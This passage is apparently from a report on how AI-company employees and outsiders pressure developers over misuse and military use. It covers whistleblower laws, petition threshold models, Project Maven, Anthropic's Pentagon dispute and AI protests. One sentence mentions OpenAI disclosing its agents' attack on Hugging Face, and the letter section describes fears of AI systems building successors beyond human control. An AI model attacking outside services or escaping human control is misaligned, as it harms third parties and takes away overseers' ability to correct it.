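AI makes searches for leakers much faster. An investigator might need weeks to compare a long article with thousands of messages, while a model could do it in minutes. According to AIWI, citing a press report, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT for leak investigations that could read internal Slack messages, emails and documents. Companies have legitimate reasons to look for leaks, since spies and competitors' informants also copy documents, but the same search finds someone who warned a journalist about a dangerous product.

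Investigators can identify a whistleblower from little evidence. Reality Winner, one of the four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity, was a contractor for the US National Security Agency in 2017 when she mailed a secret report on Russian election hacking to the news site The Intercept. A reporter showed a copy to the government to check that it was genuine. Creases in the copy suggested that someone had printed the original. Records showed that six people had printed the report and that only one of them, Winner, had emailed The Intercept from her work computer.

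An employee at an AI company should assume that her employer logs which documents she opens, and she should avoid using work devices to communicate with a journalist or lawyer. Facts that hundreds of people know are safer to pass on than facts from a small meeting. She should also ask the recipient not to show the original document to the company.

### When an inspection gives the source away

Even if an authority never reveals a name, its response can identify the source. If a regulator that has never asked about a company's fraud filter suddenly demands the latest test results, managers will guess that one of the testers talked.

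The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel modelled this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). Their model has an authority, a potential wrongdoer, and a monitor who knows the truth and can report it. The potential wrongdoer can see whether the authority intervenes, but not the report, and can threaten in advance to punish the monitor if the authority intervenes. The authority chooses how often to intervene after a report and how often without one.

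Suppose 100 companies each have one tester who could report a weak safeguard, and ten of those testers do. If an authority inspects nine of those ten companies and no others, retaliation is easy, because any manager who sees inspectors arrive knows that the tester reported. If the authority also inspects 30% of the other 90 companies at random, it adds 27 inspections. Only nine of the 36 inspections then follow a report, so a manager who sees inspectors arrive should put the chance that the tester reported at 25%.

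The random inspections also weaken the threat. The manager can still threaten to punish the tester after any inspection, but the tester then faces a 30% risk of punishment even if she stays silent, so reporting raises her risk by 60 percentage points instead of 90. Three out of four punishments would also fall on an innocent tester, which wastes good staff and makes recruiting harder. The authority can weaken the threat further by leaving more reports without an inspection, but then more dangers go unexamined.

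Chassang and Padró i Miquel also show that a lack of reports can mean either that companies are behaving well or that their threats are deterring whistleblowers, so an authority should not treat it as good news. The authority can learn which is true by changing how it responds to reports in a few places and seeing whether the number of reports changes.

An experiment supports the basic idea. Laura Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer about harassment by managers. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so that nobody could tell whether a given worker had really complained. Reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% to almost 6%, after correcting for the false complaints. The method may protect an AI tester less well than it protected these workers, who answered a confidential phone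 survey, because the tester may have to explain a technical problem that only three people understand.

Because there are only a few leading AI developers, a regulator could ask all of them for their full misuse test results every quarter. If it then received a tip about a developer's fraud filter, it would not need to make an unusual request. It would read that part of the file more carefully, and it could include its questions about the filter in a long list on other subjects.

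### Three laws compared

If a company identifies the source anyway, she has to rely on the law. The table compares the protection in SB 53 (California's law on the most advanced AI models), the EU Whistleblower Directive as applied to the AI Act, and a bill before the US Congress.

| | SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors and shareholders | Employees, and also contractors in a version attached to a defence bill |
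| Which dangers count | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of federal law |
| Who may receive a report | Managers, colleagues able to investigate, the state attorney general and federal authorities | The company, national authorities and EU bodies; the public under certain conditions | Managers, federal agencies and Congress |
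| Remedy | Court orders and legal fees | Compensation and interim relief, with retaliation presumed | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force for AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, on the Act's timetable | A bill, still before Congress in August 2026 |

SB 53 covers the fewest people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the law's protections. Kim could not have used it, since the governor signed it two weeks after xAI dismissed him. It might not have covered him anyway, because his main job was building research tools. He would have had to argue that his safety projects made him responsible for managing catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois,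 so other states may copy its weaknesses.

The EU directive is the only one of the three that sets out when a whistleblower may go public. They may do so if they have reported to an authority and it has not acted in time, usually within three months. They may also go straight to the public if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation or probably lead to no action. Once they show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had other grounds, so the employer loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, as it may be in a case like Beiermeister's.

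Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the US bill in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues call Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far because it would protect employees who report a danger even if it breaks no law. They note that federal law has used the phrase "substantial and specific" for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. The bill would also stop employers from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. Without the bill, most American employees depend on a patchwork of state laws. New York's is unusual in covering dangers that break no law.

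### The laws applied to a weak filter

Two earlier examples show how much legal protection depends on the kind of misuse. In one, a tester finds that a model poses as a bank in 60 of 200 attempts. In the other, an engineer's filter misses 45 of 150 requests for help with biological weapons. We assume that neither company has clearly broken a law.

**Under SB 53**, the bank tester has almost no protection, because a single incident has to reach the law's threshold for casualties or cause $1 billion in damage, and fraud on this scale consists of thousands of separate thefts. The engineer has a much better case, since maintaining the filter is part of managing the kind of risk the law covers. A court would still have to decide whether a 1-in-10,000 chance of an attack is a material risk. She could take her results to the state attorney general or a federal agency, but SB 53 would not protect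 her if she took them to a newspaper.

Her position improves if the company publishes the safety report that calls her filter "robust". SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so she could report a breach instead of arguing about probabilities. California's general law would probably protect an accountant who reported the same false statement to the authorities, because it covers all employees who report violations.

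**Under EU law**, the engineer's filter may be unlawful. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the EU's code of practice for these developers lists help with biological weapons as one. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe there is a breach. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it, which could help her if the company runs the required tests and then ignores the results. The code does not list ordinary fraud as a systemic risk, so the bank tester would have to find another EU law that the company may have broken. Both would also need a national court in Europe to accept their case, which is uncertain if they live and work in California.

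Under the proposed federal act, the engineer would probably be protected. A 30% failure rate on weapons requests is specific, and a court could easily find the danger substantial. The bank tester might still have no protection, because theft from bank customers is not obviously a danger to public health or safety. She could argue that some victims lose money they need for medicine, but a judge might find this far-fetched. If Congress wants to protect warnings about the most common kinds of AI misuse, it should add serious financial harm to the dangers the act covers.

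None of the three laws offers a reward. Beri and Baker recommend one, and suggest paying more than the 10–30% of penalties that the Securities and Exchange Commission pays, because AI whistleblowers may give up unusually lucrative careers. Few would collect a reward, judging by the commission's 2024 financial year, when it received about 24,980 tips and paid 47 people. Someone who reports a lawful but weak filter would get nothing even under a generous scheme, because the reward is a share of penalties and a company that has broken no law pays none.

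Legal remedies are also slow. Kim sued almost nine months after xAI dismissed him, and a trial could take years more. An employee who may need legal protection should keep a dated record of each warning and who received it. Before her first report, she should ask a lawyer which documents she may keep, because copying confidential files could give the company grounds to dismiss her.

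## Petitions, open letters and joint threats by employees

A company can dismiss one tester who complains about a fraud filter far more easily than it can dismiss 300 employees who sign a letter making the same complaint. But the first few signers take most of the risk, so an employee who would gladly be the 200th to sign a petition may never get the chance.

### Why people who agree may all stay silent

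*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining start to exceed the drawbacks. The main example is a riot, but the model also applies to strikes, where Granovetter expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones. Similarly, employees who can't afford to lose their jobs will want to see more names on a petition before they sign.

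An employee's threshold is the number of colleagues who must sign a petition before that employee will. If 100 employees have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, all of them eventually sign. The person with a threshold of 0 signs first, that signature is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, and two signatures are enough for the next person.

If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first person still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures, so the petition stops at one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A manager who saw the single signature might badly misjudge the staff, thinking that one eccentric was upset and the other 99 people were content.

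In general, if r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by step t, and F(x) is the share with a threshold of x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the second group, one person in 100 has joined and only one person has a threshold of 1 or less, so nobody else moves.

People don't follow their thresholds exactly, which can help a petition spread. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small gaps in the thresholds. If someone in the second group with a threshold of 2 signs on impulse, the petition has two names and the other 98 people follow.

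An organiser can also close the gap by collecting names in private and promising to publish them only once there are 50. In the second group, exactly 50 people have thresholds of 49 or less. If they trust the organiser, they can all sign safely, and the published list then brings in the other 50.

### Opinions and threats

A petition that states an opinion shows managers how many employees object and who they are, but managers may already know this and still disagree. A joint threat to stop work also gives managers something to lose by refusing, if they believe the threat and can't easily replace the people who make it.

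Suppose an interior ministry offers an AI company a contract worth $200 million to the company, and 50 researchers say they will leave if the company signs it. Each departure would cost $10 million in delayed work. If managers expect 30% of the researchers to leave, the expected loss is $150 million, and on financial grounds they should sign. If they expect 50% to leave, the loss is $250 million and they should refuse. The researchers could raise the managers' estimate by getting job offers elsewhere. Another 500 signatures from people with no intention of leaving would raise it much less.

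OpenAI's staff made an effective threat in November 2023, though it had nothing to do with misuse. The board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted the whole board to resign, two new independent directors to be appointed, and Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman to return. Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had reportedly helped to remove Altman, also signed, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Staff Threaten To Resign Over Altman Sacking*.

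The board resisted at first, and a company memo described "intense discussions" to unify the company. Within days Altman returned under a largely new board.

The letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees, so signers faced little risk of unemployment. Salesforce was also trying to recruit them, as Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*. The board faced losing almost all of the company's staff. Investors were also pressing the board for Altman's return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

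Many of the people who signed the OpenAI letter may not have meant their threat to quit. A former employee called it "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, and Wccftech relays reports that some staff felt pressure to sign. When more than 90% of a company has signed, the few missing names stand out, so the total probably overstates how many people wanted Altman back. But the board could not tell who was bluffing, and testing the threat would have been very risky.

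Employees who worry about misuse will rarely be in such a strong position. OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, because their equity was at stake. Staff who ask a company to turn down a profitable contract risk lowering the value of their own shares. If they quit, a competitor might hire them all and then sign the contract itself.

### Is military use misuse?

Some of the largest employee campaigns in the AI industry have been about military contracts. People who disagree about whether a war or weapon is justified will also disagree about whether providing AI for it enables misuse. Armies deliberately cause harm, which seems to fit the definition of misuse, but few people would object to a model that helped shoot down a missile aimed at a city.

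They also disagree about who should set the limits. One view is that elected governments should, because voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. Altman made a similar point in March 2026, when he said it was "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike whoever is in power. The main objection is that the law has not kept up with the technology. Legal experts told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that US agencies can lawfully buy data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance.

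The objection is strong, because a promise to use AI only lawfully offers little protection where the law sets few limits. Whichever view is right, employees who object when their company gives up contract terms or filters are objecting to weaker safeguards.

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to supply AI tools to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. The public learned of the contract in March 2018. Employees then wrote a letter demanding that Google cancel the project and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces the letter.

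More than 4,600 employees signed, and at least 13 resigned, according to Firstpost. Google's executives replied that the tools did only non-offensive tasks and would help save lives.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the Maven contract lapse in March 2019, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Fox Business' *Google won't renew controversial drone project with Pentagon amid employee backlash* reports that she gave the backlash as the reason. Managers seldom admit this so plainly, and her admission makes Maven one of the clearest cases of staff changing a company's decision.

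The employees got only part of what they wanted. Google worked on Maven for another nine months, and The Intercept (2018) reported that the company had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. Google did publish principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. That autumn it dropped its bid for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* notes that Google gave both these principles and its lack of the necessary security clearances as reasons, so the principles may not have been decisive.

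Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, so the campaign changed Google's behaviour much more than the Pentagon's. Its effect on Google also faded. In May 2024, 200 employees of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI unit, signed a letter against military contracts. They were about 5% of the unit's staff, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. In February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles, citing global competition over AI, according to The Next Web. By December the Pentagon was using Gemini, Google's family of AI models, on a new internal platform.

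### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful use". Anthropic insisted that its contract rule out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In response, the Trump administration cancelled the company's government contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk", a designation it had previously applied only to foreign companies. A federal judge later called this illegal retaliation.

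Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reports that OpenAI made its own deal within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal. She said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation deserved more deliberation. Altman later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Customers had also protested, so his response can't be attributed to employee pressure alone.

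Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their companies to keep the limits that Anthropic had defended, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. If every major developer refused the same terms, the Pentagon would find it much harder to punish one of them and buy from another. But OpenAI was already making its deal when the letter arrived, and xAI was also willing to sign one.

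On 9 March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court, in support of Anthropic's lawsuit. The signers included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. They wrote that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI, as Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*. They also argued that developers' technical and contractual limits help prevent misuse, according to OnMSFT.

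### Alex Turner's campaign at Google

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, recruited several of the people who signed the brief. He has published a long account of his attempt to change Google's contracts. The attempt began in early February 2026, after federal officers killed at least two people during immigration operations. Turner emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, asking them to stop selling services to the agencies involved. None replied. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic later that month, he began trying to stop Google from accepting the same terms.

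On 26 February Turner wrote in an internal discussion channel that Google should stand with Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. Reacting took less courage than signing a petition, and it showed everyone in the channel that others agreed. Turner privately contacted the people who had reacted, and within a day or two about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to do all he could to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's two red lines.

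Turner had concluded Google would not care much if 100 ordinary engineers left. He also thought managers could break up a group of senior staff by offering some of them large bonuses to stay. Dean helped to lead Gemini, which made him much harder to replace, and in 2018 he had signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner hoped Dean would tell Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he would leave if the company signed.

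Turner asked Dean to sign the amicus brief, and by his count he was responsible for eight of the 18 signatures from Google DeepMind. The New York Times reported that month that the brief had added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about relying on Google, which had already dropped Maven. This report is the best evidence that the campaign affected the negotiations. If it is right, the 2018 protest still made Google a less attractive supplier eight years later.

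**The proposed terms.** Turner also spent his holiday writing a 25-page alternative to "all lawful use". It had two main rules:

- Google's AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each attack.
- It would not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already identified subjects of an investigation.

The rules allowed missile defence, logistics and the analysis of identified suspects. A panel of seven senior staff would advise on contracts and could delay a contract by up to ten days. Managers could overrule the panel, but a yearly report to Google's AI staff would disclose that they had done so. Turner gave the cloud division two of the seven seats to make the plan easier to accept.

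Turner discussed the campaign with Dean over lunch in March, and says Dean did not take up the idea of leading the panel. In April, Turner sent the plan to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they never did. Meanwhile, senior managers had been assuring him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" deal.

On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees published a letter asking the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed its deal with the Pentagon at 4 p.m. that day, a few hours after the letter was published, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The deal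 had been under negotiation for months, so the letter had little chance of stopping it.

The deal allows the Pentagon to use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) notes that this wording came from a single anonymous source. According to Nolan, the contract states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts think this clause does not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told her that Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use the government wanted. He thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee against some kinds of surveillance, but warned that OpenAI had published only a small part of it.

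Turner resigned. He says he knew of only one other person who left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software.

News reports confirm the public parts of Turner's account, including the petition, Dean's signature on the brief and the main terms of the contract. Outsiders cannot check what he says about private conversations, as he admits. He also infers that Dean never threatened to leave, because he thinks Google would have won some binding limits if Dean had. That inference is weak, since Pichai might have rejected such a threat after seeing what the government did to Anthropic, or Dean might have won a concession that never became public.

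### Google's defence

Google said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). A spokesperson added that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (Engadget, *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, 2026). Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in a memo to staff that working with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies" (*Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations*, 2026).

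Hassabis had defended the change to Google's principles in an earlier interview. He said that the world had become more dangerous and that the company still required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner objects that Google can't weigh benefits against harms if it doesn't know what the Pentagon will do with the model.

Turner's objection is convincing for classified work, where Google may never learn how the Pentagon used its AI. Google's best argument is that other developers had already accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon would have had capable models anyway, and Google might have been treated as Anthropic was if it had refused. But this justifies signing a contract more than it justifies accepting weaker limits than OpenAI's. Google had turned down some military work in February, when it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms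 after an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources.

### Why the two Google campaigns ended differently

| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | More than 4,600 | More than 600 on the day of the deal, about 1,000 a week later |
| Known resignations | At least 13 | At least 2 |
| Demands | Cancel the contract and never build warfare technology | Refuse classified military work |
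| Timing | After Google had signed, but before renewal | Petition two months before signing, public letter on the day |
| Outcome | Google let the contract lapse | Google signed and defended the deal |

Under the threshold model, fewer people may have signed in 2026 partly because employees could not see that hundreds of colleagues objected, and so underestimated how many others would sign. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. One DeepMind researcher said that many staff did not know about the deal because Google had never clearly announced it.

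Employees were also easier to replace, or at least felt that they were. Laura Nolan pointed to layoffs and to companies' hopes that AI would do engineers' work. More signatures might not have been enough anyway, because refusing had become much riskier for Google. It could let a contract run out in 2018, but by 2026 the government had just tried to cut a competitor off from military suppliers.

The comparison is limited because the Maven figures come from a campaign that had run for about three months after the contract became public, while the 2026 letter was a week old when Nolan reported its total. But both campaigns had the most influence while Google or the Pentagon still had a decision to make. A letter signed in February by the same 600 people, including the about 20 directors and vice presidents, would have had a better chance of succeeding.

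### The Szilard petition

The physicist Leo Szilard helped start the Manhattan Project, but by 1945 he feared what his own government would do with the atomic bomb. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked President Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed the final version, dated 17 July.

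An earlier draft had asked Truman not to use the atomic bomb in the war at all. It drew 59 signatures, and according to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard softened it to win broader support. This added only 11 names in Chicago, which seems a small gain for giving up the original demand.

Secrecy kept the numbers down, because many people on the project did not know they were building a bomb and so could hardly object to its use. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how the petition spread quickly at the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee until military authorities stopped it, saying it was a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable weapon. At Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate the petition, arguing that scientists knew too little about politics to interfere.

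General Leslie Groves, the project's director, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to the physicist Arthur Compton, who sent it to Groves through Groves's deputy. Groves held it until August, then sent it to the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, where an assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

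The petition might have failed even if Truman had read it. A panel of four leading scientists, including Oppenheimer and Compton, had already advised that there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Truman would have had to side with seventy signers, mostly less senior staff, against that advice. The signers also had no practical threat to make, since by July the first bombs were nearly ready and the army could have used them without further help from the Chicago laboratory.

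Some of the signers may have been punished for signing. Lists in the same archive file sort them into "Important" and "Not Important", and often give the date on which they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition's text online, concludes that officials probably used the lists for retaliation. This is plausible but unproven, because many staff left when the war ended.

Szilard also had a moral reason to collect signatures. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) reminded colleagues that people condemned Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis' actions, and argued that scientists should take a moral stand too. The signers did so, and historians can read their petition today. But to influence Truman as well, they needed a way to reach him that bypassed Groves.

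### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time. The signers were mainly concerned about loss of control rather than misuse. They worried that AI systems might design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

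The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and later 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI work. OpenAI also said in a statement that the world might at some point need to pace AI progress and that the company hoped to contribute to the necessary tools (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

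Signing took much less courage than opposing the Pentagon deal at Google. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her chief executive, so even people who are usually reluctant to protest could sign comfortably. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how strongly staff felt, and no evidence that they would have stopped work. It is better evidence that people at rival companies agreed on a policy.

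Companies have thresholds too. If five developers would each slow down only after another had, all five would continue at full speed because none would go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar problem. The letter's proposal could help, since tools that let companies verify one another's restraint would make it safer for them to slow down together.

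The letter may have made it easier for the chief executives to call for a slowdown that September, by showing that their staff would support one. But Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, almost eight weeks before the letter, and OpenAI had disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face a week before it. Both companies therefore had reasons to discuss the pace of AI development before anyone signed.

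## Protest, boycotts and lawsuits from outside

People outside an AI company can't pressure it by refusing to work, and they rarely know how well its safeguards work. Unless an insider discloses something, they have to argue from published documents and harm that has already happened. But they have more freedom than employees, because the company can't fire them or take back their shares, and they haven't signed confidentiality agreements.

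### Four kinds of pressure

A campaign can damage a company's reputation, which matters to job applicants and business customers even if they never read its safety framework. It can also persuade customers to leave, especially when a rival sells something similar and switching is easy, as it is for someone who pays monthly for a chatbot. A hospital that has built its record system around one model will find it much harder to switch.

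One plaintiff with a good case can put more pressure on a developer than 10,000 protesters, because legal risk does not depend on how many people take part. If the lawsuit survives the early motions, the plaintiff can also demand internal documents and learn some of what outsiders could not know. But a lawsuit needs a legal claim, and weak safeguards often break no law.

Political attention can lead to hearings, investigations and new laws. A boycott may also weaken a company's influence over the rules it has to follow, because companies that face boycotts give less to political campaigns and politicians refund a larger share of their donations.

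### What boycotts and protests do to companies

King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, studied boycotts of US companies between 1990 and 2005 and separated two kinds of damage, a fall in the share price and bad publicity, measured by how often the national media covered the boycott. Demonstrations, celebrity endorsements and the backing of an established organisation all brought more coverage, but none of them affected the share price at first. The initial effect on share price depended more on the company. Large companies were more vulnerable, and companies with resources to spare were less so. Continuing coverage then pushed the share price down further.

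Publicity also helps to explain which companies give in. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that companies were more likely to make concessions when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputation had already declined. Studies have found that a quarter or more of prominent boycotts win some concession, but these are only the boycotts that newspapers thought worth reporting.

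Many of the concessions were also easy for companies to make. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that it said reinforced racial stereotypes. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and announced that it would spend 35% more with minority businesses. An AI developer could add a filter about as easily as Toyota dropped the advertisement, but it would have to give up much of its business to stop training new models. Campaigners who demand that it stop are therefore likely to succeed far less than a quarter of the time.

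Brayden King and Sarah Soule (2007) examined how share prices moved after protests against US companies, using protests reported in *The New York Times* between 1962 and 1990. Prices typically fell by 1% or less. They fell further when the protest got more coverage or concerned workers or consumers, and less when the media had already written a lot about the company. According to King, protests hurt share prices more when investors learned something unexpected from them.

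People who picket an AI developer over dangers it has already announced give investors no new information. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so investors could learn nothing new from a placard with the same message, though they could have from an undisclosed test result. The company's value closed at about $1.76 trillion on its first day and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Technology shares were falling generally, and nobody could distinguish a 1% effect of protest within such a large decline.

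### Dow Chemical and napalm

In 1965 Dow Chemical began making napalm, a jellied petrol that sticks to skin as it burns, for the US military to use in Vietnam. Protesters objected to how the government used the product, so the case resembles misuse by a state, although supporters of the war would not have called it that.

Pickets against Dow began in 1966, and students soon began protesting against its recruiters. In October 1967, students at the University of Wisconsin in Madison blocked a building where Dow was holding interviews. Police cleared it with clubs, and dozens of people were hurt. Consumers boycotted Saran Wrap, Dow's plastic film. The company replied that it was a supplier to the Defense Department, that military policy was the government's business, and that good citizens provide what their country's soldiers need.

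The Medical Committee for Human Rights, a group of health workers that owned a few Dow shares, proposed in 1968 that Dow sell napalm only to buyers who gave reasonable assurance that they would not use it on people. Today's equivalent would be a contract term that forbids a use. Dow refused to put the proposal to its shareholders, and the committee went to court. By the time shareholders voted in 1971, Dow had stopped making napalm, and the proposal got less than 3% of the vote.

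Dow's napalm contract had ended in 1969, when another company, American Electric, submitted a lower bid. The protests may have led Dow to bid high in order to lose, since napalm brought in less than 1% of its sales and a great deal of trouble. But companies often lose contracts on price, and Dow had kept this one through three years of demonstrations. A federal appeals court noted in 1970 that Dow had said in its own publications that it chose to keep making napalm in spite of business considerations. This is good evidence that the campaign hurt Dow but did not hurt it enough to change its managers' minds. Drafts of the 1969 bid, with the reasons for the price, would be the best way to settle the question.

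The military kept its supply either way. The photograph of a burned girl running from a napalm attack, which came to symbolize the war, was taken in 1972.

### Campaigns against AI developers

Most of the recent street protests against AI developers have been about loss of control. The largest consumer boycott was closer to misuse.

| Campaign | Demand | Scale | Company's response | About misuse? |
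|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picket at Google DeepMind, London, June 2025 | Publish the safety information promised for Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 60 people | Google said it was meeting its commitments | Partly |
| Hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Stop the race to superintelligence | One striker in San Francisco, two in London | Google said safety was a priority; Anthropic did not comment | No |
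| QuitGPT boycott of OpenAI, early 2026 | Cancel ChatGPT, at first over political donations and work for immigration authorities, then over the Pentagon deal | Organisers claimed more than 1.5 million participants | OpenAI renegotiated parts of the Pentagon deal | Largely |
| Protest at Anthropic, San Francisco, November 2026 | Ban AI systems from building their successors | More than 100 people | No concession | No |

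PauseAI, a group that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development, organised the June 2025 picket. It made the modest demand that Google keep the promise it gave at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about its safety testing. Google had since released a model before publishing a report on that testing. Such reports cover misuse as well as control. The demand suited protesters without inside knowledge because they could check for themselves whether Google had published a report.

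The hunger strikers asked for much more. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, went without food for about a month outside Anthropic's offices. In London, Michaël Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that Google DeepMind would stop releasing more powerful models if its rivals did too. Hassabis did not do so at the time. A year later he said that Dario Amodei's call for slower development pointed in the right direction. Too much had happened in between to credit the hunger strike for that statement. A hunger strike, like a resignation that involves real sacrifice, shows that the protester is probably sincere but does little to show that they are right.

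QuitGPT grew quickly after OpenAI agreed its deal with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US users removed the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. The organisers' total of 1.5 million needs more caution, because it included people who had only shared a message or signed up on a website. If 10% of them had been paying $20 a month and cancelled for a year, OpenAI would have lost $36 million, less than 0.3% of the roughly $13 billion it took in during 2025. The lost subscription revenue probably mattered less than the headlines and the many users who went straight to a competitor. OpenAI's own staff may deserve some of the credit for the changes to the contract.

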